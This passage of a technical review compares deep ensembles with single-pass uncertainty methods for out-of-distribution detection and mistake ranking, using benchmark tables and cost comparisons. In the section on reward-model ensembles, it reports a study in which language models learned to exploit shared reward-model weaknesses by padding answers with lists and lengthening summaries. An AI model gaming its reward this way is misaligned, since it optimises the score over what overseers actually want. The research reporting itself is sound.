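Features can differ without making the predictions differ in a useful way. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested whether disagreement tells you anything about an input that the members' own uncertainty does not. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as U = 1 − Σp², summed over the classes. For an ensemble, this splits into two parts:

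U(averaged prediction) = variance between members + average U of the members

The variance measures disagreement, as mutual information does when the measure of uncertainty is entropy.

Abe and colleagues trained ten ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10 and used three more trained on ImageNet. They tested all the ensembles on familiar images and on shifted ones, such as images with added blur or fog and images of the same classes from another source. The members disagreed more about the shifted images. But familiar and shifted images with the same average member uncertainty produced almost the same disagreement. The remaining difference was at most a few percentage points or was not statistically significant.

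If the match were exact, a detector that already used the members' average uncertainty would not improve by also using their disagreement. The ensemble could still be useful, because averaging five members gives a steadier estimate of uncertainty than one member does. But it would not be detecting unfamiliar inputs through contradictions between confident members.

A single larger network can provide much of the benefit of an ensemble. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one wider network that had almost the same Brier score, a measure of squared error in the class probabilities. For each image, they calculated how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on a newer test set collected in the same way.

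These results are strong evidence about familiar objects in unfamiliar images, but weaker evidence about feature collapse, because the shifted test sets contained only classes the networks had trained on. None included house numbers or other new kinds of objects, which a member could confidently misclassify because their features match those of a trained class. Repeating the analysis with unseen classes would be simple and would give direct evidence on whether ensembling remedies collapse.

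The problem also seems to lie with neural network ensembles, not with using disagreement to detect OOD data. Exact Bayesian inference averages over all possible models, weighting each by how plausible it is given the data. Abe and colleagues show that it produces more disagreement on OOD data, even after allowing for noise in the observations.

### Disagreement in larger models

The disagreement between Kirsch's sub-ensembles shrinks mostly because of averaging, so the shrinkage is not evidence of shared collapse. The total disagreement among all the members equals the disagreement between sub-ensembles plus the average disagreement within them. Suppose two members are certain of "cat" and two are certain of "dog", which gives a total disagreement of 0.69 nats. Pairing each cat member with a dog member leaves their predictions unchanged but gives two sub-ensembles with identical averages.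 The disagreement between the sub-ensembles is then zero, and all 0.69 nats are within them.

Kirsch's results for wider networks are more relevant because they concern disagreement between individual members. In ensembles of ten small networks trained on handwritten digits, members with wider hidden layers disagreed less about ordinary digits, ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. Similarly, theory predicts that under certain conditions, infinitely wide networks all learn the same function, whatever their starting weights.

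Detection did not get worse in that experiment, but Kirsch notes that an earlier study by Fellaji and Pennerath found that it got significantly worse with similar networks trained on CIFAR-10. The effect of width on detection therefore seems to depend on the data.

Kirsch also extracted ten smaller networks from one of the wide networks by switching off different sets of its weights, chosen to be as different as possible. Each still classified the digits well, but the ten disagreed nearly as much as an ensemble of separately trained networks, so a single network can contain differences that its output doesn't show. However, the entropy of their averaged prediction detected clothing less well than the original network's softmax entropy.

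### Members that learn the same function

The most thorough evidence that ensemble members make the same predictions comes from graph neural networks. These networks process connected data, such as molecules or roads, and update each point, or node, by combining its features with those of its neighbours. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) tested ensembles of five networks on eight datasets.

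The ensembles were hardly better than single networks. Ensembling raised the likelihood of the correct test labels by less than 1% on the classification tasks that Vieira and colleagues analysed in most detail. The gain on regression tasks was typically about 5% and at most about 14%. They put the usual gain in computer vision at about 20%. Ensembles of ten gave nearly identical results. The gain stayed below 3% on data that differed from the training set.

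Vieira and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between members contributed to the gain in regression. Each member predicts a mean and a variance, and the ensemble's variance is normally the average of the members' variances plus the spread of their means. Omitting the spread barely changed the likelihood on two of the three datasets, so almost all the benefit on those two came from averaging the means.

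The ensemble members agreed even where they should have been uncertain. In one task, models predict traffic speeds at points on a road network from measurements at other points. The ensemble's negative log-likelihood was 2.39 (lower is better), only slightly better than a single neural network's 2.51 and much worse than the 1.37 from always predicting the same average and variance. A Gaussian process on the same road network reached 0.98, and its uncertainty rose away from the measured points. The ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere, much as it was on the two moons dataset.

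The members agreed despite having different weights, so they apparently computed almost the same function in different ways. Averaging their weights into one network generally produced a worse model than a single member, which would be surprising if the weights had been nearly the same.

Vieira and colleagues trace this to smoothness. Combining each node's features with its neighbours' tends to make neighbouring predictions similar, and training fixes the predictions at the labelled nodes. They prove that these two facts limit how much members can disagree elsewhere. If the members fit the labels exactly, then

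total variance between members ≤ (ρ − E_min)/λ

Here ρ is the limit on a member's average roughness, where roughness is the sum of squared differences between the predictions at neighbouring nodes. E_min is the least roughness possible for predictions that fit the labels, and λ measures how well the graph connects the unlabelled nodes to the labelled ones.

A graph of three nodes in a row shows how the bound works. Suppose the end nodes have the labels 0 and 2, and a member predicts m for the middle node. The roughness is m² + (2 − m)², which has its minimum of 2 at m = 1. λ is also 2 for this graph. If the average roughness is at most 2.5, the variance of m across members is at most 0.25.

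The theorem doesn't apply to photographs, which have no such graph connecting test images to training images. The study also measured only predictions, so it can't show whether the members' features collapsed. Still, it shows that different starting weights alone don't guarantee useful disagreement.

### Members that share a pretrained network

Many developers now fine-tune a network pretrained on a large general dataset. An ensemble made this way has less variety to begin with, because all its members start with the same features. If fine-tuning changes only the output layer, the members share one feature extractor and can't undo its collapse. Fine-tuning all the weights lets the extractors become different, but they still lack one source of variety that separate random starts provide, which is different random weights for a pixel that is black in every fine-tuning image.

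The best evidence on shared pretraining comes from reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, using different random seeds. It then fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models for every task and size. All 25 had similar accuracy on familiar data.

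Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models differed more on unfamiliar data, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. They had a language model write several answers to each prompt and used one reward model to pick the best. Reward models from the same pretraining run as that one rated the chosen answer higher than reward models from other runs did. With 16 answers to choose from, two reward models from different runs picked different answers more than half the time.

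This variety made the ensembles better. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts with the largest reward models, the answers chosen by a single reward model beat the language model's ordinary output on 85.3% of prompts, according to a still larger reward model. An ensemble of five from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and five from separate runs raised it to 90%. So in this test, sharing a pretrained network cost more than half of the benefit of ensembling. (The pretraining runs also used different samples of text, so the extra variety did not come from starting weights alone.)

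Separate pretraining did not remove all the shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models to get high rewards from an ensemble of reward models, the language models still learned to exploit it. About half of an assistant's answers came to contain lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length. News summaries trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers. Averaging the reward models did not help because they had the same weaknesses.

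Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushed the answers away from the decision boundary, into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. This is the problem at (5, 5) in the two-member example. It is a harsher test than ordinary OOD detection, because training the language model is in effect a search for inputs that the whole ensemble gets wrong. The experiment compares only the reward models' outputs, so it doesn't show whether their features had collapsed.

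*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes the same limit mathematically. It proves that ensembling reduces this kind of exploitation if the reward models are unbiased, and gives the rate at which the error shrinks. But it also notes that models fine-tuned from the same base may develop correlated errors, which ensembling can't remove. These errors are the part of the earlier formula that remains however large M becomes.

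### Forcing members to differ

If random starting weights don't produce enough variety, training can encourage it directly. *Feature Space Particle Inference for Neural Network Ensembles* (Yashima, Suzuki and colleagues, 2022) does this for the members' features. Each member has its own feature extractor, but all the members share one output layer, so the fifth feature, for example, has the same role in every member. Each training step combines an update that improves the classification of the training images with one that pushes the members' features for the same image apart.

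They compared this method with ordinary ensembles and with methods that push apart the members' weights or predictions instead. The table gives the accuracy of ten-member ensembles on CIFAR-100 and on a version of it with distortions such as blur and noise.

| What training pushes apart | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, distorted CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary ensemble) | 82.3% | 52.9% |
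| Weights | 82.3% | 52.8% |
| Predictions | 79.0% | 49.5% |
| Features | 82.9% | 53.5% |

Pushing the weights apart did not help, presumably because very different weights can compute the same function. Pushing the predictions apart on training images reduced accuracy, unsurprisingly, since nearly every image has one correct label. Pushing the features apart helped slightly. On ImageNet, with five members and one training run, it left ordinary accuracy at 78.0% but raised accuracy on distorted images from 40.9% to 42.4%.

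Yashima and colleagues also mapped the parts of each image that most affected each member's prediction. The maps overlapped less between members than in an ordinary ensemble. In a picture of a lion, for example, some members relied on the mane and others on the face.

Yashima and colleagues report accuracy and calibration but not OOD detection, and there is reason to doubt that their method would prevent feature collapse. It pushes features apart only in directions that strongly affect the classification of training images. In the earlier two-number example, where x₂ is unrelated to the label, the method would not reward a member for keeping x₂ in a feature that the output layer ignores. It therefore promotes diversity in the evidence members use for the label, without helping them retain evidence that an input is unfamiliar.

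Morwani and colleagues trained the members one after another, each on features that the earlier ones had not used. The resulting models were significantly more robust to random noise in the input. This method would directly address the problem of every member relying on the same simplest feature. But later members are still trained to predict the label, so their training doesn't encourage them to keep x₂ any more than the first member's did.

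### How to measure shared collapse

None of these studies counts how often several members collapse the same natural OOD input, although the experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could train five members, fit a distance score to the features of each, and count an OOD image as collapsed in a member if its score falls within the range that covers 95% of familiar test images.

Measuring how often ensemble members collapse the same OOD images would show how much an ensemble can help. Suppose each of five members collapses 10% of OOD images. If they do so independently, all five will collapse the same image about once in 100,000 images. If they always collapse the same images, all five will collapse one image in ten. Real networks will fall somewhere in between.

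The researchers should also record which class each member maps the image to. If an image collapses in all five members but onto different classes, their disagreement can reveal it. If even one member preserves the image's unusual features, that member's distance score can reveal it. Neither disagreement nor distance would reveal an image that collapses onto the same class in all five members.

Some images will collapse in every member because they actually look like a training class. Training another set of networks with the missing classes included could identify them. If those networks can classify an image correctly, the image contains enough information to distinguish it from the other classes, and the original members lost that information.

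Researchers could use the same count to compare members that differ only in their random seeds with members that differ in pretraining, architecture or training method. Nanda and colleagues already have much of the method for this, but they would need to replace their constructed images with natural ones, and CKA with a distance score for each image.

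## How single-pass models and ensembles compare on detection, calibration and cost

Without a count of how often ensemble members collapse the same images, developers have to choose between the remedies by comparing their results. The best method depends on whether the goal is to detect unfamiliar inputs or incorrect predictions, and on how much computing power is available.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

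In 2021, two single-pass methods roughly matched five-member ensembles on the most common detection test, CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.958 for DUE and 0.967 for an ensemble, each with a standard error of 0.005. Mukhoti and colleagues measured 0.979 for DDU and 0.977 for an ensemble. Chance could explain either difference. Single softmax networks scored lower in the same experiments, at 0.932 and 0.944 respectively.

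DDU and the ensemble scored similarly on harder OOD images. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the ensemble scored 0.921 and DDU scored 0.913. With Tiny ImageNet, DDU scored 0.911, while the ensemble scored 0.901 using the entropy of its averaged prediction and 0.909 using its members' disagreement.

Benkert and colleagues got a different result in 2024 with ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-100. At detecting SVHN images, TULIP scored 0.955, SNGP 0.900, a single ordinary network 0.859 and a five-member ensemble 0.857. Ensembling didn't help deeper networks either, and with 152 layers the ensemble did worse than one network, scoring 0.822 compared with 0.851. With ResNet-50s, the ensemble was the most accurate of the four methods on familiar images, at 79.5%.

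Part of TULIP's lead may come from longer training, since it trained for 400 passes through the data while the ordinary networks and SNGP trained for 200. TULIP and SNGP also have a Gaussian process output layer, which the ordinary ensemble lacks. When Liu and colleagues tested SNGP's two changes separately in ensembles, this layer produced most of the gain on images. The ordinary ensemble's poor result therefore doesn't show that its members' features had collapsed.

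### Different results for the same method

Several groups have rerun each other's methods on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The table gives the AUROCs from the DUE, DDU and TULIP papers and from a calibration study by Postels and colleagues.

| Experiments | Network | One softmax network | DUQ | SNGP | DDU | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUE paper, 2021 | Wide ResNet | 0.932 | 0.940 | 0.940 | – | 0.967 |
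| DDU paper, 2021 | Wide ResNet | 0.944 | 0.937 | 0.940 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| Calibration study, 2022 | ResNet-50 | – | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.663 | 0.937 |
| TULIP paper, 2024 | ResNet-50 | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.976 | – | 0.943 |

DUQ scored 0.927 with a ResNet-18 in its own paper. It did slightly better in the two experiments with wide residual networks and much worse in the two with ResNet-50s. The ResNet-50s also classified familiar images less accurately, at 86.0% and 88.9%, compared with about 95% for the wide networks. Such poor classification could hurt detection whether or not the features had collapsed. The gradient penalty's instability in deep residual networks may explain the low accuracy.

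Tuning may have widened the gap. Benkert and colleagues tried two published settings for DUQ's gradient penalty and kept the more accurate one. In the DUQ paper, the penalty improved detection but reduced accuracy, so the setting they kept may have been the worse one for detection.

DDU's fall from 0.979 to 0.663 is the largest in the table. The architecture alone can't explain it, because Mukhoti and colleagues found that DDU also did well with a ResNet-50. The training recipes must have differed a lot, since an ordinary network reached 96.0% accuracy in the DDU paper and 88.2% in the calibration study. Postels and colleagues also chose each method's regularisation strength by validation loss, which can't reveal collapse.

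SNGP's scores in the table range from 0.925 to 0.976, a spread more than five times the gap between DUE and the ensemble. SNGP scores below the ensemble in three rows and above it in one. A lead of one or two hundredths in a single paper is therefore weak evidence about which method will work better elsewhere. Ensemble scores also vary but never fall below 0.937, perhaps because ordinary training has fewer settings to get wrong.

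### Picking out mistakes when conditions change

Calibration normally compares a model's confidence with its accuracy, but distances and densities aren't probabilities, so Postels and colleagues tested a weaker property, which is how well the uncertainty score ranks a model's wrong predictions above its right ones. They measured this with AUROC, treating mistakes as the positive cases.

This test used CIFAR images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, each at five strengths. Other networks were trained to label every pixel in street scenes. One set of scenes consisted of real photographs with added corruptions. The other came from a driving simulator, where the networks were trained on midday scenes and then tested on scenes with a setting sun and increasing rain.

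| Score | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Corrupted street photographs | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | – | – | – |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

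The ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with different units switched off at random, did best overall. Both need several forward passes. DDU was worse than plain softmax entropy on every dataset. Its score of 0.467 on simulated driving means that a wrongly labelled pixel was slightly more likely to be rated as more certain than a correctly labelled one, rather than less. Adapting DDU to pixels may have hurt its results, because Postels and colleagues had to fit a mixture of 20 Gaussians to the features at each position in the image. But they did the same for MIR, which trains a network to reconstruct its input, and MIR scored 0.744.

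Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP is the only single-pass method that consistently beats softmax entropy. It did so on the first three datasets, but it was slightly behind on simulated driving, the most realistic of the four shifts. The ensemble had a small lead there, which disappears on their second measure of how accuracy improves as one keeps only the more certain predictions. So no method clearly beat softmax entropy on simulated driving.

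Results on CT scans give more reason to doubt SNGP. Benkert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s to recognise organs in scans taken along one plane of the body, and tested how well each score detected the networks' mistakes on a mixture of scans from that plane and another. SNGP beat softmax confidence in only two of the six combinations of planes, while TULIP beat softmax confidence in all six, by 0.007 to 0.024. The task may suit TULIP particularly well, because the way it fits the layer weights probably singles out hard familiar images. The experiment didn't include ensembles.

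### Why a good detector can rank mistakes badly

A score can detect out-of-distribution images well but fail to detect wrong predictions, because whether an image comes from the training distribution doesn't depend on what the model predicts. Suppose half the test images are foggy, and a score gives every foggy image a high value and every clear one a low value. Its AUROC for detecting fog is 1. If the classifier is right on 90% of both kinds of image, the score's AUROC for detecting mistakes is 0.5. The score helps find mistakes only if fog makes them more likely. With 95% accuracy on clear images and 60% on foggy ones, its AUROC for detecting mistakes is about 0.75.

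The earlier cat and dog centroids, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), show how the ranking can go wrong. An image with features (0.5, 0.5) is halfway between the classes, so its predicted class is little better than a coin toss, yet its certainty is 0.61. If fog moves an easy cat picture to (3, −2), its certainty drops to 0.0003, but the prediction is probably still right because the picture is far on the cat side of the boundary. The distance score correctly reflects that the foggy picture is more unusual, but it is a poor guide to which prediction to trust.

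Postels and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that features contain much information unrelated to whether a prediction is correct. Their second, more theoretical explanation is that a density score uses one fixed set of weights, whereas a full account of the features an input might have would average over all the networks that training could have produced. This may matter, but it can't be the main reason DDU ranked mistakes so badly, because softmax entropy also comes from one set of weights and did better.

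DCU is a better example than DDU of a good detector that ranks mistakes badly, because DDU also detected house numbers badly in the calibration study. DCU first trains a network to match altered copies of the same image, then fits Gaussians to the network's features. Its AUROC for detecting house numbers was the highest, at 0.992, but its AUROC for finding mistakes on corrupted CIFAR-10 was only 0.794, close to softmax entropy's and well below the ensemble's.

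The comparison is also somewhat unfair to DDU, which uses softmax entropy, not density, to measure uncertainty on familiar images. In the DDU paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, DDU's class probabilities had an average calibration error of 0.85%, the same as an ordinary network's and slightly above an ensemble's 0.76%. A developer who uses density and softmax entropy as intended should therefore do about as well on familiar images as with an ordinary softmax network.

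A single-pass score can rank mistakes well if it comes from the prediction itself. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested DUE on a medical benchmark of about 750 cases, where the task is to predict how much a treatment will help each person. DUE's uncertainty score here is the variance of the predicted treatment effect. Each model passes 10% of cases to an expert. Choosing those cases by uncertainty instead of at random cut the error on the rest from 0.91 to 0.48 for DUE and from 1.14 to 0.76 for a five-member ensemble.

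### The uncertainty benchmark on ImageNet

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested the same distinction on a larger scale. They reimplemented 19 methods, tuned each one and ran most of them on ImageNet with five random seeds, starting from a pretrained ResNet-50. The detection task was to tell ordinary ImageNet photographs from mildly corrupted ones. The task for mistakes was to rank wrong predictions as more uncertain than right ones on ordinary photographs.

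Across the methods, the AUROCs for detection and for ranking mistakes had a correlation of −0.25, so success at one task didn't predict success at the other. The Mahalanobis score was the best at detection and the worst at ranking mistakes. Its lead in detection came partly from tuning, since Mucsányi and colleagues had fitted it to this level of corruption, and the lead disappeared at the next level up. Deep ensembles came third on both tasks.

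DDU had the lowest AUROC of all the detectors, at 0.675. One possible reason is that it had too little data to estimate its covariance matrices, a problem that also arises on CIFAR-100. ImageNet has at most 1,300 training images per class, fewer than the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50.

The second-best detector, ahead of the deep ensemble, was an ensemble of heads on one shared feature extractor, which cannot undo feature collapse. But Mucsányi and colleagues tried up to 14 ways of turning each method's predictions into a score and reported the best. When they used the standard disagreement measure, the shared-extractor ensemble did no better than an ordinary network. That measure also had rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 with the members' average entropy across the 12 methods that produce both. Abe and colleagues likewise found that disagreement adds little to the members' own uncertainty.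 Both findings come from tests on familiar classes only.

The benchmark also gives reason for caution about all the CIFAR-10 results. Mucsányi and colleagues repeated their experiments on CIFAR-10, and on nine of the 13 tasks the ranking of methods had a correlation below 0.5 with the ranking on ImageNet. As images were more heavily corrupted, uncertainty scores got worse at finding mistakes on CIFAR-10 but stayed almost as good on ImageNet, even when accuracy there had fallen below 25%.

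### Larger and pretrained networks

ImageNet-O is a harder detection test. Its photographs show unseen classes and were selected because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence. In 2021, Mukhoti and colleagues used it to compare DDU with ensembles of three models.

| Network | Softmax entropy | DDU | Ensemble, entropy | Ensemble, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.507 | 0.594 | 0.512 | 0.555 |
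| Wide ResNet-50 | 0.504 | 0.632 | 0.518 | 0.580 |
| VGG-16 | 0.505 | 0.517 | 0.519 | 0.566 |

All the scores are low. DDU did best with the two residual networks, and disagreement did best with VGG-16, which has no residual connections. Disagreement also beat the entropy of the averaged prediction for all three networks, so it seems to add information here that the entropy lacks. However, the way the images were selected puts softmax scores at a disadvantage, and averaging confident predictions removes only part of that disadvantage.

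Benkert and colleagues tested TULIP on ImageNet in 2024 by adding internal classifiers to networks that were already trained. On corrupted images, TULIP raised the AUROC from 0.867 to 0.885 for a ResNet-101 and from 0.822 to 0.851 for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Accuracy didn't change, because the original network still made the predictions. The comparison included Monte Carlo dropout, which scored 0.877 with the ResNet-101 and 0.839 with the vision transformer, but not deep ensembles.

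Ensembling also improves vision transformers. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) reports that an ensemble of three, each pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet, reached 82.19% accuracy, compared with 80.67% for a single model. If the ensemble may decline to answer, it can classify 67.9% of the images with a 5% error rate. Each member went through the whole training process separately, including pretraining. This avoids the loss of variety that Eisenstein and colleagues found in reward models with shared pretraining, but few developers can afford to repeat pretraining. The experiment compares ensembles with ordinary transformers, not with distance-based scores.

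A pretrained feature extractor may matter more than any of these methods. Khanna and colleagues reached 0.983 on images similar to CIFAR-10 with a simple distance score on DINOv2 features, while the DDU paper's best score against CIFAR-100 was 0.921. The OOD sets differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they make DINOv2 features an obvious baseline for any new remedy.

Gillis and Trappenberg give DUQ, DDU and DUE their top rating for OOD detection, and the main source they list for it is the DDU paper itself. Later results for DDU on ImageNet and for DUQ with ResNet-50s suggest that the rating is too high as a general rule.

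### Training time, prediction time and memory

Postels and colleagues timed the methods on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-50 on one GPU. They didn't time an ensemble, so the last row is the time for one ordinary network multiplied by five.

| Method | Training, ms per image | Prediction, ms per image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.14 | 0.36 |
| MIR | 1.34 | 0.55 |
| DDU | 2.26 | 0.49 |
| SNGP | 2.47 | 0.44 |
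| DUQ | 3.68 | 0.35 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten passes | 1.13 | 5.17 |
| Ensemble of five | 5.70 | 1.80 |

DUQ is slow to train because of its gradient penalty. The penalty depends on the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels, so each training step has to differentiate that gradient with respect to the weights. Van Amersfoort and colleagues put DUQ's training time at 3.5 times that of an ordinary network. DUQ may also need more passes through the data. Benkert and colleagues trained it for 600 passes, compared with 200 for an ordinary network, which would bring its training compute to about ten times that of an ordinary network, or twice that of a five-member ensemble. The penalty is used only in training, so DUQ predicts as fast as an ordinary network.

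Estimates of how much spectral normalisation adds to training time vary. SNGP took more than twice as long to train as an ordinary network in the calibration study, but about the same time in the DUE paper. DUE took 107 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10, compared with 103 for the ordinary network. The computation needed for normalisation depends on the number of weights, not the batch size, so it should take a smaller share of training time with large batches. The two studies also used different networks and code.

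An ensemble of five needs five times the memory of an ordinary network, and either five times the prediction time or enough hardware to run its members in parallel. TULIP needs about 1.5 times the memory of an ordinary network and roughly the same prediction time.

DDU stores a covariance matrix for each class, so it takes little memory on CIFAR-10 but can take far more on ImageNet. With ten classes and 640 features, the matrices contain about 2 million distinct numbers, a small addition to a wide residual network. With 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, full matrices would contain about 2.1 billion, more than 80 times the number of weights in a ResNet-50. The Mahalanobis score uses one matrix for all the classes and needs only 2.1 million.

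Ensembles that use less compute may lose the variety that makes an ensemble useful. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2026 finding by Zamyatin and colleagues that the members of a BatchEnsemble compute nearly the same function and detect OOD inputs poorly. They also recommend comparing methods at equal compute, because an ensemble's fivefold compute could go to one larger network instead. The main comparisons of DUE, DDU and TULIP with ensembles don't equalize compute.

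### Which method suits which need

A deep ensemble is the safest choice for deciding which predictions a person should check, if resources allow. It usually improves accuracy too, and its results have varied less between research groups than those of the single-pass methods. Monte Carlo dropout ranked mistakes about as well and takes no more computation to train than one network, so it suits a hospital that can wait for several passes but can't train several networks.

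For a car with little computing time and memory, SNGP is a reasonable first choice among the single-pass methods, since its score reflects the prediction as well as the distance from the training data. The simulator and CT results are a reason to check first that it beats plain softmax entropy on the task. DUE is better tested for predicting quantities. A developer who can't retrain an existing network could add internal classifiers, as TULIP does.

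DDU makes most sense for finding unfamiliar inputs when something else judges the predictions, as in active learning. When Mukhoti and colleagues used DDU to choose which handwritten digits to label, they reached 90% accuracy with 160 labels, compared with 245 for softmax entropy. An ensemble of three, with disagreement as its score, needed 155 labels but required training three networks after every round of labelling.

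### Why these tests do not isolate feature collapse

A low AUROC can come from collapsed features, a crude score, an output layer that ignores useful features, poor training, or OOD images that look like a training class. The comparisons between methods change several of these at once. DDU, for example, differs from an ordinary ensemble in its spectral normalisation, its score and the number of networks. The experiment proposed earlier for counting shared collapse, which scores each ensemble member's features, would also show whether the ensemble's usual score misses evidence that the features still contain.

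The VGG-16 result on ImageNet-O comes closest to such a test, because the single network and the ensemble members were all ordinary VGG-16s. Feature density in one network scored 0.517, barely better than chance, while disagreement between three networks scored 0.566. This gap would fit either of two explanations. Each network may lose the evidence that an image is unfamiliar, but in a different way from the others, or the features may still contain the evidence and a Gaussian for each class may be too simple to detect it. A second score on the same features, such as the distance to the nearest training image, would help distinguish these explanations.

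Detection tests with corrupted images have a different problem. They can penalize a network for ignoring mild corruption, which a good classifier should do. If a network gives a slightly blurred cat the same features as a sharp one, it will classify both correctly, but the test counts the blurred image as a missed detection. In the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, the corruption reduced accuracy by 27%, so the network still classified more than half of the corrupted images correctly.
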